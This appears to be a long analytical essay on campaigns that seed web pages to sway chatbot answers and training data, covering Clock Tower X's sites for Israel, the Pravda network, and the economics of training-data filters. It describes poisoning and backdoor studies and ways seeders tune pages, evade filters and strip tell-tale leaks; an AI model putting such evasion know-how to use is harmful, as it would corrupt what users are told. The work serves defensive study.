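The contract describes the work as a nationwide campaign "to combat antisemitism". Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, first reported that Clock Tower X had to deploy "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Neither party has publicly defined "GPT framing". According to Greatreporter's *What Exactly Is Israel Doing to Influence AI Bot Responses* (2026), each month the firm also had to make at least 100 original pieces of media and 5,000 variants, and at least 20 new web pages on priority search terms. Most of the contract concerns ordinary publicity. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) listed videos and podcasts for young Americans, a target of 50 million paid views a month, and messages on the Salem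 Media Network, a conservative broadcaster where Parscale is an executive.

By spring 2026 the firm had set up at least eleven websites, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. Each has its own name and identity. Paxpoint is about Israel's commitment to peace, Justorium is a blog on law, Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker and Cognitura as a platform for research and education. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, the network published hundreds of pages of articles on the war. *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026) quotes one passage claiming that Iranians saw in the strikes "the possibility of liberation".

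The campaign's methods partly support the prediction that seeders will improve their writing. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* describes how Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages it would use. The team found that AI platforms were most likely to pick up well-sourced, tightly organised pages in a factual tone, and wrote its pages that way. But these pages reach few people, since most of the sites average only a few hundred visitors a month, according to Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*.

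Every site carries a disclosure. Clock Tower X (2026) states on its campaign material that it distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel" and that the Department of Justice has more information, as FARA requires. The firm also sends the government copies of what it publishes, and the Department of Justice lists at least 38 such filings between 29 May and 2 August 2026. Few corporate publicity campaigns leave a record this detailed.

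### What the money bought

Reports put the value of Clock Tower X's work at $6 million, $9 million or $46.5 million. The figures fit together if each filing covers a new sum:

| Filing | Terms | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Four monthly payments of $1.5 million | $6 million |
| December 2025 | A $6 million lump sum and $3 million for advertising | $9 million |
| June 2026 | Seven monthly charges of $4.5 million, April to October | $31.5 million |
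| Total | | $46.5 million |

The June amounts come from the contract that Clock Tower X filed. The December amount is uncertain. Shaw and Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, both read the December filing as raising the total from $6 million to $9 million, which would make the overall sum $40.5 million. Treating it as a separate $9 million gives exactly the $46.5 million in the Quincy Institute's report. That reading also fits The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026), which found in a May filing that the firm had already received over $15 million.

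There is no separate public figure for the cost of the websites, and headlines that describe a $46.5 million effort to train chatbots are misleading. The Intercept found that about $6 million had gone to SparkFire, a company that uses AI to persuade people by text message, and just under $5 million to a firm run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. The June contract labels all seven charges "Digital Advertising".

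### Parscale's defence and his critics

Parscale told the Washington Examiner that it hadn't uncovered anything, since his filings already disclosed the sites. He denied running a "foreign influence campaign" and said he was correcting false Iranian claims that careless outlets had repeated. He called making sure that AI systems contain accurate information "ethical and critical". Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, was more modest. He told Axios that nobody can persuade AI systems directly and that the work consists of "making sure your facts are eligible" for an answer, which any press officer could also say.

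Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, replied that Israel's efforts were "anything but normal lobbying activity" and that he had never heard of a lobby manipulating search results. Novelty is a weak argument against a practice. Holman also objected to secretive work through social media influencers, a stronger complaint, but one that concerns other contractors. According to The American Conservative's *FARA Filing Shows Plans to Promote Pro-Israel Messaging*, his group and the Quincy Institute complained to the Justice Department that influencers paid to promote Israel had not registered. The magazine also criticised the plan to integrate messages into Salem's programmes because it could blur the line between editorial judgement and paid content. That criticism fits the concern about hidden sponsorship better than anything on the websites does, because listeners who trust a radio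 host have no footer to check.

Hervé Letoqueux of Check First, an organisation that works against disinformation, told Drop Site News that the sites' sourced and moderate presentation suits chatbots, which tend to set out several sides of a dispute. Gökmen (2026) reports in *Israel funded $46.5M campaign to influence AI responses on Gaza war* that Letoqueux said a chatbot asked about genocide could repeat the sites' account as one side of the debate. But the Israeli government's position is one side of that debate, and a balanced answer would include it whoever supplied the wording. His concern is stronger if the user mistakes a government's view for an independent assessment.

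A newer project for the same government, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, takes imitation further by looking like an American think tank. It began publishing on 6 August 2026. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that an advertising firm called Piro created it and put out more than 100 reports without bylines in just over a week. A detection tool rated 11 of 12 sampled reports as machine-written with high confidence, though such tools make mistakes. A small disclaimer names the Israeli government's advertising agency. Piro advertises content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", while its co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, describes the work for Israel as putting accurate, sourced facts on record. Some of the reports contradict the Israeli government's claims, which makes them look more independent and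 may also make them more accurate.

### Whether the sites reached the models

Early tests found little effect. In March 2026 the Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude to cite any of the sites. In April Axios searched ChatGPT using language from one of the sites, and ChatGPT cited none of them. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its information but declined to publish data.

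Drop Site News' July investigation, *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train "AI" Chatbots*, claimed that the campaign had succeeded. When its reporter asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, the chatbot answered "Yes", and its top source was Allyvia, one of Parscale's sites. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the network. According to the investigation's figures, reported in Siasat's *Israel is paying millions to influence what AI tells you about Gaza*, Common Crawl captured pages from ten of the sites 912 times between January and June, with two captures in January and 376 in May. It had archived about 85% of the network's pages, compared with about 2.5% of the much larger Russian network's.

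The two sets of results are compatible. The early tests did not cover Perplexity or Copilot, and the sites had barely entered Common Crawl at the start of the year. A question about military cooperation closely matches what Allyvia exists to promote, so it was a favourable test. The citations are evidence of live search, not of training. The captures are closer to evidence of training, but they predate filtering and may count the same page more than once. A small network can also more easily have a high share of its pages archived than a huge one, without having more text in the archive.

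Drop Site also concluded that Gemini and Copilot had drawn on the sites' content, but outsiders can't inspect either model's training data. The article mentions an Anthropic study in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Planting a backdoor is much easier than changing a model's account of a war that millions of pages discuss.

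News outlets in several countries repeated Drop Site's findings and credited it openly, but a reader who counted their articles as separate confirmations would make the mistake that false independence relies on. Drop Site's investigation and the Quincy Institute's report on Israeli lobbying aren't independent either, since the same person wrote both, according to N1's *Izrael plaća milijune kako bi AI chatbotove naučio kako govoriti o Gazi*. N1 also reports that Israel seemed dissatisfied with Parscale's results, and Porath (2026) takes a similarly poor view of the wider effort in *Israel's flailing chatbot army*.

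Tests of whether chatbots use the Hanover Institute as a source also conflict. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* reported that Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing it in reply to neutral questions. Novara Media put similar questions to the same two chatbots and Claude for *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, and none of them used it. Chatbots can pick different sources from one day to the next, so a handful of questions can't show how often they use the institute.

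### How far the three objections reach

Clock Tower X seems to fail the test of purpose, but outsiders can judge this only because the law forced it to publish its contract. The Arle dam company would not have to file one. A developer who excluded sites based on FARA records would catch only the campaigns that obey the law, which would give foreign governments one more reason not to register. Without such a filing, an outsider would have to guess a publisher's purpose from its pages, and well-made pages reveal little about it.

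It is hard to accuse websites of hiding their sponsor when they name it on every page. Critics can fairly say that the footer notice is easy to miss. As The Intercept points out, a chatbot user would have to ask for sources, open the site and scroll to the bottom to see it, and some chatbots have described the sites without mentioning it. But the AI developer's own software may remove the footer, and it would be odd to exclude a publisher for concealing something the developer had deleted when the developer could keep the footer instead.

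A small audience is weak evidence on its own that a page was written for machines. Most doctoral theses, parish council minutes and hobbyists' guides have few readers, and some of them are very useful. Low traffic becomes suspicious only alongside other facts, such as a large budget and a steady flow of polished articles. Data filters don't usually have traffic figures, and a seeder who expected developers to use such figures could buy visits.

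The strongest objection to this campaign is that its sites falsely appear independent. A reader who finds Fact Signal, Justorium and Cognitura on different days could easily mistake them for three organisations, and a model trained on their text without the footers is even less likely to connect them. Unlike purpose, common ownership is something a developer can sometimes check, and here the sites disclose it. But the objection is to counting one publisher eleven times, so a developer could meet it by treating the eleven sites as one source and limiting their combined weight, without excluding their content.

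## The view that defenders should raise costs, not end influence

Limiting the combined weight of Clock Tower X's eleven sites would leave their articles in the training data but make each extra site worth less to the Israeli government. The third view generalises this approach. Its supporters accept that developers can't remove every seeded text and regard some persuasion as a normal part of public life. Their goal is to make writing for machines no cheaper than persuading people. By this standard, a filter is good enough once the cheapest way to change what a model says about the Arle dam is to persuade people openly and honestly.

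Nobody seems to have defended this goal in full for training data. The closest statements come from neighbouring fields. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a study of attackers who plant harmful examples in a model's fine-tuning data, estimates the computing time for one such attack (about 76 hours on a graphics processor for a small benchmark) and argues that defenders should plan around the resources attacks require. In web search, Google (2024) introduced new spam rules partly so that people who make helpful content would succeed "ahead of those who engage in spam". The rest of the case must draw on older work in economics and computer science on how people respond to tests.

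### Costs that honest authors find easier to pay

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses hiring to show how a costly act can carry information. An employer can't see how productive an applicant is, but can see whether they have a degree. In the standard version of the theory, a degree is informative even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as productive people find it easier to get. If everyone found it equally hard, the employer would learn nothing from it.

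Spence's employer needs a signal that costs the wrong applicants more. A link from the Arle angling club works in the same way if a writer with something true and interesting to tell anglers can get it at lower cost than a contractor can. Parity requires less. It means only that the contractor saves nothing by writing for machines, and if the contractor and the hydrologist face equal costs, a developer still can't tell them apart.

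*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a test whose subjects can change themselves to pass it. A player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a second player, Contestant, sees it and may alter his features at a cost. Rejection is worth −1 to Contestant and acceptance +1, so he makes a change only if it costs less than 2. A seeder can make the same comparison in dollars and rewrite a page whenever the rewrite costs less than a place in the corpus is worth.

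Their example is a school that favours children from homes with many books, which leads parents to buy an attic full of unread ones. Suppose a place is worth $200 to any family, a book costs $4, and the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books. If it sets the bar at 100, a family with only 51 will buy 49 more for $196. If it expects this and sets the bar at 149, only families that started with 100 or more will find the purchase worthwhile. The school now admits the right children, but a family with 100 books has to spend $196 on books it won't read. A data filter strict enough to deter seeders could similarly force honest authors to spend effort on polish that their readers don't need.

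Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a message. Removing a link to malicious software, for example, is expensive because the purpose of the message is to spread that link. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the cost estimates were off. For the Arle contractor, praise for the dam is the equivalent of that link. But the hydrologist's essay praises the dam too, so a fair filter can't use the feature that a seeder is least able to give up.

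Some of the effort a test provokes is welcome. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, describe a student who can study, cheat on the test or look up homework answers online. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark and an hour of looking up answers adds 3 to the homework mark. If only the test counts, the student cheats. If both marks count equally, study earns 4 points an hour and cheating earns 3, so the student studies. But if each kind of cheating adds 5 points an hour, half an hour of each adds 2.5 to both marks, and no weighting of the marks will make studying the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that only this kind of substitution makes it impossible to induce the wanted effort, and that whenever any reasonable rule can induce it, a simple weighted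 sum can too.

A developer could apply this by scoring text quality, links and human readers together. The contractor can buy any one of them, but a good local publication earns all three with the same work. The combined score is useful only while buying all three costs more than running the publication. Language models have made polished text very cheap, so most of that cost now comes from links and readers.

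Even expensive effort may not produce better text. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming as a change that improves the classifier's verdict but not the quality its designer cares about, and improvement as a change that improves both. Suppose a filter rewards citations. If citing sources makes authors check their facts, the filter will make the web more accurate. But if careful authors just tend to cite more, the contractor will add citations to careless articles. Counting citations on existing pages can't show which is true. The paper proves that reliably designing rules that cause improvement requires solving a hard problem of cause and effect.

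They give one hopeful exception, which is that rewarding a symptom of quality can still cause improvement if improving is the cheapest way to produce the symptom. The angling club's link doesn't make an article accurate, but if checking the facts with anglers is the cheapest way to get the link, rewarding links will make articles more accurate. Parity doesn't depend on this exception, because a contractor who spends $400 on a beautiful, misleading article has still paid the full price, even though he gamed the filter.

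### What happened to bought links

Search engines have tried to make artificial influence more expensive since before anyone filtered training data for chatbots. Google counts links from other sites in a page's favour, so people buy them. According to the marketing agency PMG, when Google told sites not to pay for links, people turned to guest blogging, in which a company writes an article that links to its own site and asks or pays another site to publish it.

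In January 2014 Matt Cutts, then the head of Google's team against web spam, declared guest blogging finished as a way to gain links. Cutts (2014), in *The decay and fall of guest blogging for SEO*, reprinted an email from an agency that offered him an original, well-written and relevant article, along with a "contribution", in return for a link or two that would pass on ranking credit. Even if the article had been good, the link would have been bought. Cutts advised site owners to accept guest posts only from people they knew well or would vouch for. In a reply below the post, he said that the default answer to such offers used to be yes and should now be no. This also made it harder for honest guest writers to place their articles.

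Google also changed how it treated the sites it caught. Penguin, its 2012 algorithm against link spam, at first penalised whole sites, and a site that had removed its spam could wait a long time for the next refresh to lift the penalty. In 2016 Google made Penguin run continuously and reduce the value of the spam itself, as Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time* explains. Google (2022) said its SpamBrain system could detect both sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on, and that it would cancel the credit from such links. Google's John Mueller later said of links made to manipulate rankings that "most of those links do nothing" (Search Engine Roundtable, *Most Links SEOs Make To Gain Rankings & Manipulate Search Are Ignored*, 2023). If he was right, a buyer has to pay for several links to get one that works. But Google benefits when buyers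 believe this, and Mueller gave no figures.

Meanwhile, part of the trade moved to what it calls digital public relations. Search Engine Journal (2021) sums it up as "Create something worth linking to and tell others about it." Mueller said that he loved some of this work and thought it a shame that people lumped it in with spammy link building. The discussion he joined began when someone remarked that a scramble to recruit digital PR staff would raise their salaries, which suggests that earning links takes skilled labour. This is roughly what supporters of parity hope for, since people who once bought links now pay for publicity that has to interest people.

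But the evidence for such a shift is thin. It comes mostly from people in the trade, none of whom measures how much link buying stopped. Search Engine Journal itself considers some definitions of digital PR a new name for low-level link building, and Stickyeyes' *why digital pr is on the agenda when it comes to seo* (2021) reports that the term has historically divided search marketers.

Buyers also looked for ways to use other sites' reputations. Google's 2024 rules describe people who buy the lapsed web address of a medical site and fill it with casino pages, hoping to benefit from the old site's reputation. Others place pages on a respected site whose owner barely supervises them. Google was still closing loopholes like these twelve years after Penguin. It can at least correct a ranking when it next crawls a page, whereas a developer can't easily correct a trained model.

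### The arithmetic of parity

A simple model shows how good a filter would have to be. Suppose that a seeded text costs c, an honest text with the same effect costs h, and the filter catches a share q of seeded texts. Only 1 − q of the seeded texts survive, so the seeder has to pay for 1/(1 − q) of them to get one into the corpus. Each survivor therefore costs c/(1 − q). Setting this equal to h gives

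q = 1 − c/h.

Suppose a machine-written article costs $2 and an honest one costs $400. The cost per surviving article is then equal when q is 99.5%. The contractor publishes 200 articles about the Arle dam and loses 199, so the survivor has cost $400, as much as the hydrologist's essay. These prices are invented, but a low c is realistic. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that malicious authors can use language models to generate poisoned content on a large scale with little effort. It adds that, unlike human readers, models don't get bored by repetitive or obviously fabricated text.

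Honest authors can use AI too. If it cuts h to $40, the filter needs to catch only 95% of seeded texts. That makes the developer's job easier, but $1 million now buys 25,000 texts instead of 2,500. Parity fixes the ratio between the two prices but doesn't limit the total amount of persuasion.

The filter will also remove some honest texts. If it removes a share f of them, each honest text that survives costs h/(1 − f). When f is 20%, the $400 essay costs $500 on average. Parity then requires

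(1 − q)/(1 − f) = c/h,

which means that an honest text must be 200 times as likely to survive as a seeded one at the first set of prices, and 20 times as likely at the second. With f at 20% and h at $400, the required q rises from 99.5% to 99.6%, because the filter's mistakes have raised the price that seeders must match. Averages also hide who bears these losses. A company that publishes 100 honest essays can budget for losing 20, while a resident who writes only one may lose everything.

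No filter can achieve so wide a gap against well-made seeding, because its catch rate and false-positive rate can differ only by a limited amount. The earlier filter, which caught 30% of seeders and discarded 25% of honest advocates, would produce parity only if seeders already spent 93% as much as honest advocates. So in the model, filters deal with cheap text, and the seeders' own expenses deal with the rest.

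There is one rough measurement for text at the bottom of the scale. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense, and looked for its pages in FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus made from Common Crawl. Two of the crawls behind FineWeb had captured 36 maze pages, and one of those pages ended up in the corpus. It included a sentence about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas, and FineWeb's language filter was 98.5% confident that the page was English. This implies a catch rate, q, of about 97%, though the sample is far too small for a precise estimate. At that rate, if a nonsense page costs a tenth of a cent to make, each one that gets through costs less than four cents. Nonsense persuades nobody, but the result suggests that a high catch rate alone does little against text that is almost free.

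Some of q comes from losses outside the filter. Graf and colleagues count a planted text as included only if someone can inject it into a web page, a crawler captures it there, and it survives processing and filtering. Suppose half of the targeted pages accept the text, crawlers capture 40% of those, and 2.5% of the captured texts pass the filter. Then 0.5% survive overall, which is low enough for parity at the first set of prices, although the filter catches only 97.5% of the texts that reach it. A contractor who owns the sites and invites crawlers in avoids most of the earlier losses, so the filter has to catch a larger share of that contractor's texts.

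The model assumes that influence grows in proportion to the number of surviving texts. Graf and colleagues cite evidence that surprisingly few documents can poison a model, whatever its size. At $400 each, the 250 documents in the backdoor study would cost $100,000, which many attackers could afford. Honest persuasion cannot plant a hidden trigger, so it provides no price for defenders to match, and developers need to exclude backdoor texts altogether.

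### What each defence costs each side

A developer can raise c instead of q. Suppose the contractor wants 1,000 articles about the dam in the corpus, and the developer adds three defences one after another. The prices are again invented.

| Defence added | What the contractor must buy | Average cost per article | Honest authors most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One article at $2, copied 1,000 times | Under 1 cent | None |
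| Duplicate removal | 1,000 rewritten articles at $2 each | $2 | Few |
| Cap of 50 articles per owner | 20 owners that look unrelated, at $3,000 each | $62 | Large publishers |
| Track record | An established site for each owner, at $1,000 each | $82 | New authors |

With all three in place, each attempt costs $82, so the filter needs to catch only 79.5% of seeded articles to raise the average cost of each one that gets through to $400, the price of an honest essay. If AI cuts the honest price to $40, the contractor pays about twice as much as an honest author even before any filtering of the writing. Most of the $82 goes to identities and history, which need not get cheaper when writing does, though software may make convincing identities cheaper to run.

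Duplicate removal is the defense that harms honest authors least. If a newspaper sells an article to ten others, it removes the extra copies but keeps the article in the corpus. The contractor can easily get around it, though, by having each copy rewritten for $2.

A cap on one owner's share of the training text could raise the contractor's costs far more, though no developer seems to have publicly described one. A flat limit would throw out most of a national newspaper's archive, so it would be more sensible for a developer to limit each owner's share of the text on one subject. Even that could exclude useful text, since the local water authority may have written most of what is worth reading about the Arle. The developer would also need to know who owns each site. The cap would bind Clock Tower X, whose sites name their sponsor, but a network that hid its sponsor would be counted as many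 owners. Unless someone investigates hidden networks, the cap would give sponsors a reason to conceal themselves.

Developers could check a site's track record with public data. Common Crawl regularly publishes maps of which sites link to which, and Ostendorff used releases from 3 to 15 months after his main one to test whether sites kept their rank. A developer could require a site to have held its links for two years before trusting it. This would stop a contractor who needed results quickly, unless it bought an expired address with an existing history, a practice Google's rules already address. It would also shut out the residents' new site while the public was debating the dam. A patient government could get around the requirement by starting its sites early. Cutts's advice suggests that newcomers could gain trust by having an established site publish their work.

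### Deleting text or giving it less weight

Down-weighting keeps a suspicious text in the corpus but reduces its influence, for instance by including only one flagged page in ten. It can destroy parity when seeded text is cheap to produce, though many people would consider it gentler than deletion, and the change to Penguin looks like a precedent.

Let w be the share of its normal influence that a flagged text keeps, and assume that influence is proportional to weight. A seeder pays c/(1 − q + qw) for the influence of one full text. With c at $2, q at 99.5% and w at one tenth, that comes to about $19, compared with $400 under deletion. Even a perfect filter couldn't raise the price above c/w, or $20. Honest authors gain much less from downweighting. If the filter wrongly flags 20% of their essays, their average cost falls only from $500 to about $488.

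Deletion suits cheap text, but down-weighting is better when seeded text is costly and well made. If each of the contractor's articles costs $82 and the filter flags all of them, cutting their weight to a fifth raises the price of one full article's influence to $410. Filters also make most of their mistakes on such text, and a resident whose article they flag by mistake still keeps a fifth of her influence.

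Google's treatment of bought links falls between the two policies. Google cancels the credit from the link but can leave the page in its index. A developer could copy this by ignoring bought links when choosing which sites to crawl and judging the text separately. The dam company's articles would then have to get into the training data without the advantage the company paid for.

### Rich advocates and adaptable seeders

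One objection is that parity favours whoever has money. At $400 a text, the dam company can buy 2,500 articles with $1 million, while forty residents writing in the evenings might manage 80. Jono Alderson, a developer at the search-software company Yoast, made a similar complaint about digital PR in the 2021 discussion that Search Engine Journal reported. He thought search rankings should go to whoever answers the question best, "not the company which paid an agency the most".

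The objection is stronger when influence is worth more to some participants than to others. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, a contestant pays to pass whenever passing is worth more than it costs. A company that expects to make $50 million from the dam will therefore pay far more per article than a resident who hopes to save a footpath. If the price rises equally for everyone, the people with the least money at stake drop out first. Defences that rely on time, trust or caps on each owner are fairer in this respect than those that only raise the price of each text.

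Supporters of parity can reply that wealth already buys advertising, lobbying and press officers, and that anyone designing a filter to correct this would have to decide how much each side of a dispute may be heard. Parity aims only to remove the extra advantage that comes from flooding crawlers with cheap text. The reply is reasonable, but how reassuring it is depends on what honest persuasion costs and whether true claims are cheaper to spread than false ones.

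The other objection is that a fixed filter becomes a target. The calculations above treat q as a constant, while Hardt and colleagues start from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. If the contractor studies the filter until half of its $2 articles pass, its price per surviving article falls from $400 to $4, although the developer has changed nothing. Market Brew's imitation AI platform shows that seeders already do this kind of study. Anyone can also download some of the classifiers that score web pages, including a fast version of an educational-value classifier that Ostendorff used.

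Secrecy offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that information leaks, and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders, which would give a well-connected agency one more advantage over the residents. Still, uncertainty can help defenders. A seeder usually can't tell whether its text had any effect until a new model comes out, and even then the evidence is unclear. Similarly, a buyer learns less when a link's credit is cancelled without notice than when the link is openly penalised.

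Part of the problem is that a pass mark lets seeders stop improving their articles once they reach it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who may not fully understand a classifier and who put in enough effort to pass it with reasonably high probability, rather than aim for the highest score. Seeders who behave this way would stop once their articles were likely to pass. The Olmo 3 team repeats its best-scoring pages, which gives seeders a reason to keep raising their scores but not to make their articles more accurate.

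A developer who wants parity therefore has to measure repeatedly how much a seeder must spend, using testers who try hard to succeed. *Pick Your Poison* warns that researchers often test defences against attackers who choose their poisoned examples at random, and that such tests can drastically underestimate the danger. The paper is about backdoors, but the same mistake is easy to make with seeding. A filter that catches 99.5% of last year's spam may catch very little from a contractor who has practised on it. The developer could hire a team, give it a budget and a harmless invented claim, and record how much it spends to get the claim past the filter.

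## Whether careful seeding can still be told from advocacy

A hired team could show how much it costs to get an invented claim past a filter, but not whether anyone could have told its pages from those of honest advocates. The three views first differ on whether that distinction can be made. If careful seeding leaves traces that advocacy doesn't, developers can exclude it without losing much else. Otherwise, they have only its cost to work with.

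Almost all the evidence concerns campaigns that somebody had already exposed, so it applies mainly to careless seeders. But it records what gave each campaign away, so we can ask how hard it would be for a more careful seeder to avoid the same mistake.

### Planted comments and ordinary ones

Graf and colleagues came closest to measuring how well existing filters separate planted text from ordinary text. They used a method called HalfLife to study short comments that outsiders add to other people's web pages. They sampled 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and worked only on saved copies to avoid harming real sites. They replaced existing comments with planted ones that averaged 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction tool and filters used for Olmo 3. Each percentage below is the share of what reached that stage.

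| Stage | Share that got through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages combined | 0.13% |

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of pages is about twice Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 team's documents, which is 0.067%. This comparison overstates the threat because it assumes a planted comment on every page that has comments, and because a 37-word comment is far less text than an encyclopedia article. A posted comment has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus.

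The filters barely distinguished planted comments from genuine ones. Of the genuine comments that survived extraction, 7.2% passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of the planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant. The filters stop planted comments mainly because they stop nearly all comments. Nobody built them to find planted text, so a purpose-built filter might do better.

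The likely reason is that the filters judge whole pages, so a comment is kept or removed along with the article above it. Revising the planted comments over several rounds did not significantly improve their survival. Graf and colleagues therefore propose checks that don't depend only on wording. Developers could process comments separately from articles, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare successive crawls of a page and treat new comments as riskier. A seeder with its own websites avoids all of these checks but has to run the sites. The survival rates come from a simulation with one set of filters, and some real sites block automated comments in ways that can't be seen in a saved page.

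### Addresses already on a list

For its April 2026 audit, DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl for campaigns whose web addresses it already knew. The archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, but a single monthly release contains roughly 2 billion pages. DFRLab's prediction that this text will "almost certainly" skew future AI answers on Russian foreign policy goes well beyond what a count can support.

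DFRLab tested whether a model had learned such text by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training, the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it completed the rest word for word. The model's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer, so the test can't show anything about Pravda.

Older material gave mixed results. The model almost exactly reproduced a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab checked several pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, and found that the archived copies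 had no article text, because the articles load only when a browser runs the page's code. Glassbridge's paid press releases load normally, and the model completed almost word for word a release for a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary.

Near-exact recall is good evidence that a text was in the training data, though the model could have learned the RT article from copies on other sites. Failure to recall a text is weak evidence that it was absent, because models seldom memorise text that appears only once or twice. Neither result shows how the model would answer a question about Ukraine.

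DFRLab could run these checks because it had the addresses, but addresses are easy to change. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) writes that Pravda, which has about 150 sites, keeps adding new ones and republishes other outlets' stories, so blocking its sites leaves the same claims available elsewhere. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation and sells AI developers a service for excluding such sites. Her point is also a reason not to rely too heavily on her employer's lists, and a first-time seeder such as the Arle contractor wouldn't be on any list.

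### Traces of cheap production

Careless production can expose a campaign even when nobody has listed its sites. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard et al., 2026) compares 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that impersonated news outlets with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from the press group SIPA Ouest-France. The websites belonged to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation exposed by security researchers at Insikt Group and by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online.

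Fifty of the 84 sites had leaks, meaning leftovers of the instructions to a language model or of its replies to the operator. The most revealing was a ten-point checklist, still in the published article, confirming that the text condemned the French and Ukrainian presidents, presented Vladimir Putin positively and omitted all references to other media. Only 238 articles, 9% of the total, contained leaks, but they exposed most of the sites because each site published about 30 articles on average and one leak was enough.

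Other differences appeared only when the team compared many articles. Nearly 10% of the campaign's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the press articles. Quoted sentences made up 11% of the average campaign article and 32% of the average press article. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups differ in authorship, purpose and source, and that they did not check their leak detector against human judgement.

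Most of these traces would be easy to remove. The team found the leaks by having an open language model read the articles, and an operator could do the same before publishing. Rewriting the articles would remove shared sentences. Quotations are harder to fix, because a journalist can check an invented one, and getting a genuine one usually takes an interview or some research.

Icard and colleagues also tried to identify the models behind the articles. Their test relies on the fact that language models asked to rewrite a text tend to change it less if a machine wrote it. Five of the seven models they tried showed the expected pattern, including all three that Insikt Group suspected, but the pattern was strongest for a model that nobody had suspected. Each model needed an average of 95.5 hours of graphics-processor time to process about 5,000 articles, and developers filter billions of pages.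 Even a fast and perfectly accurate test would show only that a machine wrote the text, which may also be true of an honest advocate's article.

### Flooding and gaps in coverage

In their audit of chatbots and Kremlin claims, Alyukov and colleagues asked instead whether publishing in bulk works at all. They reasoned that if Pravda had successfully groomed the models, its influence should appear across all kinds of prompts, but if chatbots had merely run into data voids, it should appear only where reputable outlets had written little.

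Three of their 13 prompts concerned well-known claims that the press had debunked, five came from a NewsGuard report, and five matched details found only in Pravda's stories. About 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 34 answers (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts, 20 to the team's own obscure prompts, and none to the prompts about well-known claims. Only four of the 34 used a Pravda link to support a claim. Most of the others called the claim unverified or tied it to disinformation, though about a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

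Chatbots cited Pravda on subjects where it had almost no competition, which weakens the case that flooding works. Sadeghi says the network publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, and if volume were enough, the stories it repeats most should have influenced the chatbots most. Alyukov and colleagues don't think the network deliberately targeted those subjects, because it mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject.

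NewsGuard had reported a much higher figure a month earlier, finding that ten chatbots repeated Pravda's claims about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, relied on obscure ones, and grouped answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The two sides disagree less than their figures imply, because Sadeghi also blames data voids. One of her main examples is a Danish fighter pilot whom Russian media invented and almost nobody else had written about.

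The audit was small, as Alyukov and colleagues stress. It repeated 13 questions, all in English, so its answers carry less information than answers to the same number of separate questions would. According to DFRLab's figures, Common Crawl held only 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024, so the chatbots of April 2025 had probably had little chance to learn from them by that route. The audit is evidence against claims that flooding had already worked, but models trained on the 40,000 articles that followed would need a new test.

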